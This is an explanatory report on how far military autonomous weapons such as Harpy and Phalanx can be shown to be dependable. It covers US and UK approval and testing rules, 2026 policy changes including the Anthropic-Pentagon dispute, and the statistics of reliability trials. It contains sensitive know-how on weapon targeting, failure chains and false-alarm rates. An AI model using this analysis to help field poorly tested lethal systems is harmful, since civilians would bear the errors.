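# Military autonomous weapons: evidence that they are dependable, and limits on where and how they are used

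## What dependability means for a weapon that chooses its own targets

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons in service since at least 1980 and have mostly used them against radars, warships and incoming missiles. The person who activates one decides to use force but does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Engineers call a system dependable if trust in it is justified. For an autonomous weapon, that trust has to rest on what people know beforehand: how the weapon performed in trials, how it works inside, how it has behaved in service, and what is likely to be in the area it is going to.

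### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive under which American forces develop and use these weapons, classifies them by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software can still search for targets, track and rank them, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as a person makes the selection. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank does not. So if an officer orders an attack on any tank of a given model within a valley, and the weapon picks the actual tank, the weapon is autonomous.

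An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon watched by a person who can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The weapon does not wait for that person's approval before it attacks.

Harpy is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, in this case a radar, and then dives on it. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" in *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025). According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, it patrols an assigned area and attacks any hostile radar that switches on nearby. IAI also advertises that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. This more or less settles the classification, because users can't select a particular radar they don't know about.

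Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships at close range under the crew's supervision. It detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft automatically, firing 4,500 rounds a minute, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that users of such close-in guns can cancel or suspend an attack.

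Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous can depend on the mode it is used in, so the product name isn't enough to classify it. The defence publisher Janes reports that Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of Harpy, combines Harpy's radar homing with a camera and a person in the loop. Mini Harpy is semi-autonomous when the operator picks the target through the camera. If the seeker picks the target and the operator can only veto it, the weapon is operator-supervised. IAI also lists a fully autonomous mode.

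Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. The ICRC, for example, counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a person lays them and something in the environment later sets them off, whereas the Department of Defense excludes them from its directive. At the United Nations, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has provisionally defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Under its *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon can still meet this definition even if a human set the parameters of the target.

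None of these definitions mentions machine learning, the technique by which software derives its rules from data. A weapon counts as autonomous if a sensor reading, compared with a general description of a target, triggers the attack, so a pressure plate is enough. Air-defence systems can also qualify, and the ICRC observes that they generally run simple, rule-based software. Machine learning makes the comparison harder to inspect, but the user's basic difficulty exists without it.

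### Faults, errors and failures

The usual vocabulary for dependability comes from computing, particularly from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* originally defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted", and alternatively as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The alternative definition is more useful for weapons because every weapon fails sometimes, and anyone who applies it has to state which failures they will accept and how often.

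In their terms, a failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or suspected cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never affect anything outside the system.

Dependability has several attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service. Harpy is available if it can launch, with a working seeker, when its users need it. Reliability is continuity of correct service, which for Harpy means searching and homing correctly for as long as it is in the air. Engineers usually express reliability as the probability that a system performs as required for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions, and the figure means little without those conditions. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and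 the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, such as an intruder's change to the list of radars that the munition may attack. Avižienis and colleagues add maintainability, and they warn that some attributes, such as availability and safety, conflict. They also treat every attribute as a matter of degree and probability, because no real system is totally reliable or safe.

A hypothetical loitering munition that works roughly like Harpy shows how the terms fit together (its internal design is a simplification, not IAI's). Its seeker measures the frequency and pulse pattern of every radar signal it receives, and a computer compares the measurements with a stored library of enemy radars. If they match, the autopilot dives the munition at the source. In this example, there is a civil air-traffic radar inside the search area.

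1. A worker fits the seeker with a component that drifts when hot. This is the fault, and in a cool test hall it stays dormant.
2. Two hours into a flight on a summer day, the component warms up and drifts. The fault is now active.
3. The seeker records the civil radar's frequency slightly wrong. The wrong value is the error, and so far nothing outside the seeker has changed.
4. The seeker passes the value to the computer. At this point the seeker has failed, and from the computer's side its failure is an external fault.
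5. The computer finds that the wrong value matches an enemy radar in the library. Its code is running exactly as the programmers wrote it.
6. The munition dives and destroys the civil radar. The weapon as a whole has failed.

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

The chain could have broken in several places. The civil radar might have been off that day. A second sensor might have contradicted the first, or a temperature check might have ended the mission, and the fault would then have wasted only one munition. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe when, to an acceptable extent, all its failures are minor ones like that. Defense Update describes Harpy as a fire-and-forget weapon, so its design has no person near the end of the chain.

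Suppose now that the component is sound, but whoever compiled the library gave one enemy radar a frequency band wide enough to include the civil radar. Every part works and the munition meets its specification, but it destroys the wrong radar. This is a specification fault, and people may not recognise the result as a failure until they see its consequences. Verification checks a system against its specification, so it will not find this fault, but validation might, because it checks the specification against the real task.

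An enemy can also cause the weapon to fail, for example with a decoy transmitter. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. The ICRC holds that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, because they face more enemy countermeasures and unforeseen interactions. That seems right as a default assumption, and it is a reason to doubt any reliability figure from trials without an opponent.

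Every munition in the batch carries the same library, so if one dives on the civil radar, the next one to fly past will very likely do the same. Avižienis and colleagues call failures that come from similar errors common-mode failures. They matter for the statistics of testing because, where they are possible, twenty munitions are not twenty independent chances of choosing correctly.

### Hitting, sparing, foreseeing

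People who argue over whether an autonomous weapon "works" can mean that it hits its target, that it avoids harming anything else, that its users can foresee what it will do, or that they may lawfully use it. A weapon can have any of these properties and lack another.

Take hitting and sparing first, with invented figures. Munitions of the kind just described recognise 99 out of 100 enemy radars, and they wrongly mark 1 out of 100 other transmitters as an enemy radar. The share of non-targets that a system wrongly marks is its false-alarm rate. Over an area with 2 enemy radars and 200 other transmitters, the munitions will on average mark 1.98 enemy radars and 2 harmless transmitters. If they attack whatever they mark, about half the attacks go to the wrong object, and the maker can still truthfully advertise 99 per cent recognition. With *T* targets, *N* non-targets, a recognition rate *h*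 and a false-alarm rate *f*, the long-run share of wrong attacks is

*Nf* / (*Th* + *Nf*)

IAI advertises "unmatched mission success in combat" for Harpy. Even if true, this claim is only about hitting targets. It does not establish *f*, and *N* is not a property of the weapon.

The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It explicitly says this does not mean never engaging. A munition that never attacks anything has a false-alarm rate of zero, but it is useless. The definition gives no number for acceptable levels, so someone has to decide what they are.

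The third property, predictability, concerns what a weapon's users can know about what it will do. Defense Update praises Harpy for being less predictable than ordinary anti-radar missiles, but it means less predictable to the enemy, which is not a defect. Users also need to know more than how the weapon works. A person who lays a mine knows that a footstep will set it off but cannot predict who will step on it.

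The ICRC argues for prohibiting weapons whose behaviour users cannot understand, predict or explain, because users cannot direct such a weapon at a specific military objective and using it amounts to "blind firing". It applies this argument to weapons whose learned behaviour can change after activation, and to complex swarms, whose behaviour users could forecast only as a probability distribution. It concludes that such machine-learning weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature. The argument is persuasive for weapons that change after activation, because a test done before launch may not describe how they later behave. It is weaker for swarms, because reliability is a probability for every system, and artillery shells scatter too. A swarm's unpredictability should count against it only if nobody knows the distribution for the conditions of use, or if the known distribution is too wide.

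### Lawful use

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, are directly relevant to these weapons. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians.

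Using an entirely reliable weapon can still break these rules. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle can be a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A weapon that recognises this model of vehicle without error will still recognise it as a target after the army returns it to its owner. Similarly, if Harpy hits an enemy radar on the roof of an occupied apartment block, it has hit the kind of target it was designed to hit, but the attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the radar.

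An unintended engagement does not automatically violate the law of war. Lawyers assess proportionality by what the attackers could expect when they decided to attack, not by the outcome. Technical evidence therefore matters legally, because what a commander can reasonably expect of a weapon depends on what people have learned about it.

With an ordinary weapon, the commander can form that expectation about one target at one moment. The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can assess anything. The commander must therefore be satisfied beforehand about every strike that could follow, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period of operation. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as one attack and when it starts, but the dispute makes little practical difference here. Nobody makes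 a second assessment after a fire-and-forget launch, so any assessment has to come before it.

### Two ways to lower the risk

In the earlier example of a search area with 2 enemy radars and 200 other transmitters, about half the attacks hit the wrong target. One remedy is better evidence about the weapon. If trials establish that the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100, the expected share of wrong attacks falls to about 9 per cent. If they do not, the developers know what to repair. The other remedy is to leave the munition unchanged and restrict where it is used. Over a stretch of sea with 2 other transmitters instead of 200, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 would make about 1 per cent of attacks wrong. The GGE on LAWS draft provides for both remedies, through testing with realistic simulations and limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements.

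Relying on the narrower setting also requires evidence about the place itself. Somebody has to establish that only two other transmitters are there and that no more will arrive while the munition is in the air.

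## What governments require before a weapon is approved

Before fielding an autonomous weapon, a state has to decide how much evidence is enough and who judges it. The United States has published detailed rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the source of the American definitions above. President Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive, and his administration is pressing officials to approve weapons sooner.

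### Testing under the 2023 directive

The first requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has to approve each attack, so a commander could satisfy the requirement by choosing the area, time and kind of target before launching the weapon. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

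A weapon's hardware and software must go through verification and validation. Developmental tests must then check whether the design works, and operational tests whether the weapon works for its users in realistic conditions. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and check that the weapon withstands cyberattack. If the weapon contains AI, they must confirm that its developers can quickly reprogram it on new data.

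All this has to give the Department of Defense "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and that it is robust enough to keep failures and their consequences to a minimum. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. A munition without a radio link can't get that input, so it must be able to break off the attack on its own. The directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a munition that searches a whole province for a day meets this requirement if the commander intended that area and duration.

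Testing continues after the first operational trials. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic testing across the armed forces, can order the services to collect data from weapons in use. Testers must also check that any later change to a weapon hasn't weakened critical safety features. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, the director can require separate tests of that state. For example, if engineers programmed the radar-hunting munition described earlier to keep circling after it loses satellite navigation, testers would have to find out how it behaves in that state. A change in how a weapon moves between states may require repeating operational tests of the whole system.

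The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. The rule is sensible because a new civil radar in the search area can make a munition more dangerous even if the munition itself has not changed.

The directive gives no figure for any of this. How much evidence is "sufficient" depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, which is reasonable, since a weapon that might hit an airliner needs stronger evidence than one that might hit a buoy. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee how "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" are set, but the directive does not specify them. Two officials could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test report and both claim to have followed the rules. A figure would also have made clear how many tests are needed to show that a weapon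 meets it.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

In the United States, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and another round of approval before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

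At the first review, reviewers check the design and the plans, including whether the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets and whether the planned tests are adequate. At the second, they check the results. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the input data or the way forces use the weapon.

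A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Adding one radar to a munition's library changes its targets, and as the earlier example showed, one badly chosen frequency band can lead the munition to destroy a civil radar. Whether such an addition is substantial is a matter of judgement. The directive still requires the change to be tested, but the senior officials may not review it.

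Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack objects, not people, to defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack objects to defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

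The ship's Phalanx gun described earlier fits the second exemption. Harpy would fit none of the exemptions if the United States bought it today, because it hunts for radars without a supervisor. Mini Harpy would also need the review, because a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous. The exemptions depend on intended use, so commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in any other way.

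In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The testing requirements are in another part of the directive and still apply, as they do to exempt weapons. But the reviewing officials, who are outside the programme, no longer check that the tests were done properly. Under the 2026 defence act, whose text AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces, the secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The same rule applies to any successor directive.

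Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the department applies these requirements. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has shared little about the reviews or the weapons that go through them.

### The overdue rewrite and the draft defence act

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. Press reports in late September said the update had not appeared, and there was still no public sign of it in early December. The department may have finished a version without releasing it, but the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public text.

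The new version of the directive is difficult to predict from the memorandum, which orders agencies both to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to put AI through rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard. It also asks for standard test methods within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range. It does not itself relax any test, so its effect will depend on which existing tests the officials rewriting the directive decide are unnecessary. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

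The department is setting up a new command for drones and robotic weapons without waiting for the new rules. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is to be initially operational by 1 October 2027, and that the department planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence act that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. Weapons would have to let operators intervene or stop an attack, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

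The repository may be the most useful part. A near miss harms nobody, so without a duty to report it, only the people who saw it may learn from it. Records from many units could show that a fault recurs across a fleet, which matters especially for munitions that share software.

The House committee's version would tell the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. As of July 2026, both texts were committee drafts, and Liang called final passage of the Senate provisions uncertain.

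The same Senate draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Under the directive, the office already sets standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and decides what data to collect from weapons in service. A smaller office could perhaps do this for a few large programmes, but it would probably struggle to do it for many cheap drones whose software changes every few weeks.

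### Counting delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. These range from jammers to guns, and many are not autonomous weapons. But a supervised autonomous gun that shoots down drones over an occupied base is generally exempt from the senior review, so the main checks left are the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which the memo is meant to speed up.

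According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Any refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the counter-drone task force. If an approving official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. Where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approvals while the paperwork continues. In a corrected copy of the guidance dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and dropped a line that had promised a lawyer's help in coordinating a fielding review (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

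It is right to count delay as a risk. A base without working defences may lose people to a drone that an approved system would have stopped, and an approval process that records only accidents caused by weapons will miss those deaths. But the memo, as these reports describe it, requires officials to explain a refusal and does not require them to explain why they approved a poorly tested system, so a busy official will find it easier to approve.

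The memo also requires officials to reuse earlier evidence. If one service or agency has already cleared a configuration, a use or a test result, others facing the same threat must use that documentation to speed up their approvals. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The department adds that the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

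Repeating an identical test at a second base usually wastes time, so the principle is sound. But two bases can face the same threat in very different surroundings. As with the radar-hunting munitions described earlier, a gun with an unchanged false-alarm rate will make far more mistakes beside a busy town than in an empty desert. The desert tests remain valid for that rate if harmless objects look much alike at both places, but they can't establish how many of those objects are near the town. The memo's safety therefore depends on whether officials treat a busier sky as a material change.

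### Ten replies about ten projects

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published some evidence on whether the teams that build weapons follow written requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examines the department's approach to "responsible AI", which is based on ethical principles adopted in 2020, six tenets from 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort.

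The auditors selected ten AI projects, whose uses included automatic target recognition, and surveyed ten parts of the department about them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the ten officials' replies. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

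We can't tell from ten replies how common these problems are. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and GAO did not choose its ten at random. Even if it had, three "don't knows" out of ten would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true share. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have decided how to monitor the system.

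The reply about risks is particularly hard to interpret. A team may have identified risks only because it looked for them, so the other four projects are not necessarily safer. The officials were also describing their own work, and nobody tested a weapon as part of the survey.

The survey shows that some gaps exist. For at least three projects, an official close to the work could not tell auditors whether anyone would keep monitoring the system in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. The rules are stricter for weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the ethical principles and the 2022 plan, and a weapon that needs senior review can't be fielded without a monitoring regime. If any of the three projects is a weapon that needs senior review, its team has a compliance problem to solve before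 fielding it.

GAO's findings about the department as a whole are firmer because they come from records rather than a small sample. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible for them had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Directive 3000.09 relies on this plan for its definition of "robust AI", so an unfinished plan also weakens the weapons rules. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fill staffing needs and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

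### Legal reviews and the British approach

Besides testing a weapon, a state has to check that it can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party. The United States is not, but its policy also requires legal reviews. The directive requires a preliminary review by lawyers before formal development, a full one before fielding, and a review of any modifications.

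Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon depend heavily on engineers. They can tell from a description whether the weapon's effects are banned outright, but to establish whether users will be able to direct it at military objectives, they need to know how often it confuses a target with something else, and in what surroundings. Hegseth's memo generally gives lawyers ten days to review counter-drone weapons, counted from when they receive the necessary information. That may well be enough for a familiar jammer. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the deadline matters less than whether the information includes a false-alarm rate measured in conditions like those of use.

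The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Unlike the American Directive 3000.09, it applies to AI across all of defence, from office software to weapons. It requires teams to manage ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for this. Each policy omits some systems that the other covers. A munition with simple, rule-based software falls under the American directive but may not count as AI under the British rules. A program that recommends targets to a human planner can do great harm through bad advice, but only the British rules cover it, because the directive applies only to weapons.

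British policy also calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. This phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one about appropriate judgement. In both countries, legal reviewers and testers have to decide what the wording means in practice for each weapon.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, set its own limits in contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove the two restrictions, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

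Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, but argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. Because the objection is to current reliability, good enough test results would remove it.

The Pentagon replied that the government, not a contractor, should have the authority to decide on lawful uses. NSPM-11 later made this general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to temporary waivers. Dependability is another argument for the policy, because a weapon whose supplier can switch off its software during a war has poor availability, however accurate it is.

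"Any lawful use" does not answer the claim that the models are unreliable. A weapon that fails often can be lawful to use if its failures endanger no civilians, even though the troops who rely on it may die. A better answer for the Pentagon would be that its own tests should catch an unreliable model. The directive requires tests of the whole weapon, and a model too error-prone for use over a town might be adequate at sea with a second sensor to check it. Anthropic would not necessarily know about that sensor. But a developer may know of weaknesses in its model that a weapons tester would not think to look for. The value of the supplier's ban therefore depends largely on how good the government's tests are. If they are thorough, the ban adds little safety and blocks some acceptable uses, but if officials rush or skip them, it may be one of the few remaining safeguards.

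### Faster fielding or fuller testing

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". When he announced the new command in September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he complained that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". Delays harm soldiers who have to go without the weapon. Test results also become outdated. If an enemy changes its jammers every month, a two-year trial mostly measures performance against jammers that are no longer in use.

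Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, however, warned Hegseth that a hurried rewrite of the directive risked friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that American forces could lose the bases and overflight rights they depend on in other countries after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. This argument is speculative, since he offers no case of it happening, but he identifies a risk that a test against passive targets would miss.

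Testing doesn't always delay weapons. GAO argues that troops adopt AI more quickly when they have grounds to trust it. An earlier GAO report, covered in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), recommended updating the Defense Department's test policies so that troops could get weapons sooner. Fixing a fault in a prototype is also easier than recalling ten thousand munitions with the same fault during a war.

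How much testing should come before approval seems to depend on the weapon. Interim approval on limited evidence is reasonable for a supervised gun that defends a remote base against drones, because delay leaves the base at risk, the harm from mistakes is fairly contained and a person can stop the firing. The case for fuller testing is much stronger, even in wartime, for a munition that flies out of contact over an area with civilians. Nobody can intervene after launch, and a fault may be discovered only after it has harmed people.

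Early fielding can make up for shorter trials only if it produces evidence. Crews must record failures and near misses, and someone must analyse them and order corrections. This is the weakest part of the American plans, because the administration is shortening approvals while proposing to cut most of the budget of the office that would direct data collection from weapons in service.

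## How many tests a reliability claim needs

The American directive requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon without specifying a failure rate. If officials specified one, they could calculate how many trials would support it. For autonomous weapons, that number ranges from a few dozen to more than any armed force could carry out, depending on the claim.

### The failure-free test

Suppose that a munition fails each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, and that no trial affects another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p*, testers need a run of successes so long that a munition that bad would rarely produce it. If they want confidence *C*, the chance of such a lucky run may be no more than 1 − *C*:

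(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95 per cent confidence and a failure probability *p* of 1 in 100, the required number of trials is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. At this confidence level, the number is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to show that a claim of one failure in a billion needs about three billion failure-free runs.

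Testers can also decide beforehand to tolerate one failure. They then have to add the chance of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left side, and the test gets longer. At 95 per cent confidence the numbers are:

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials, no failures | Trials, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

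The 95 per cent means that a munition that fails 1 time in 100 or more would pass the 299-trial test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a munition that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good. A team that extends its test after every failure until the results meet the target loses this guarantee, because it gives a bad munition several chances to pass. Statisticians have designed sequential tests that let a team stop early and keep the guarantee. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by learned models, describes one that needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials.

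Small trials prove less than they seem to. Twenty successes in twenty trials sounds convincing, but the survey puts the lower bound on the success rate at 83.2 per cent, so the robot could still be failing one time in six. (The survey uses a two-sided bound. The formula above gives 86.1 per cent.)

A good munition can also fail a strict test. One that fails 1 time in 2,000 is twice as reliable as a 1-in-1,000 requirement demands, yet it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with testing AI systems, sets limits on both errors, accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. A test of about 19,500 trials that allows up to 12 failures would have a 95 per cent chance of rejecting a 1-in-1,000 munition and about an 80 per cent chance of accepting the 1-in-2,000 munition. The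 figures in the table are therefore minimums, and a realistic programme may need several times as many trials.

### Where trials run out

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that their rates are acceptable.

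Aircraft designers faced this problem earlier. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this limit would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

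They also asked whether programmers could test less by removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures are found first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

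Littlewood and Strigini have a simple formula for how far a clean record reaches. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nobody had any earlier reason to trust or distrust it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would need to have already observed a billion failure-free hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

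Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, meeting even the aircraft standard takes only 1.3 years of testing. An autonomous weapon's recognition software may qualify. A radar-hunting munition, for example, makes few decisions to attack, and engineers could replay millions of recorded signals through its software in a short time. But someone has to know the correct answer for each recording. The replays also don't test the seeker or the airframe, and they can't include signals that nobody has recorded.

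### Adding what engineers already believe

Before a trial, engineers have usually analysed the design, run simulations and perhaps built similar weapons. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with test results to give a probability that the failure rate is below some limit. Ordinarily, an assessor must state a complete prior distribution, meaning how plausible they considered each possible failure rate before the trials. Few people can justify a complete prior, and when the trials produce no failures, the resulting probability depends heavily on the prior's details.

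Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 per cent sure the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal. The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the least confidence after the tests. Call the goal *ε* and the assessor's belief that the design meets it *θ*. If there are no failures, the worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at *ε* and all the doubt just above *p*, the limit the assessor wants to claim. The number of failure-free trials is then

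*n* ≥ ln[*C*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *C*)*θ*)] / ln[(1 − *ε*) / (1 − *p*)]

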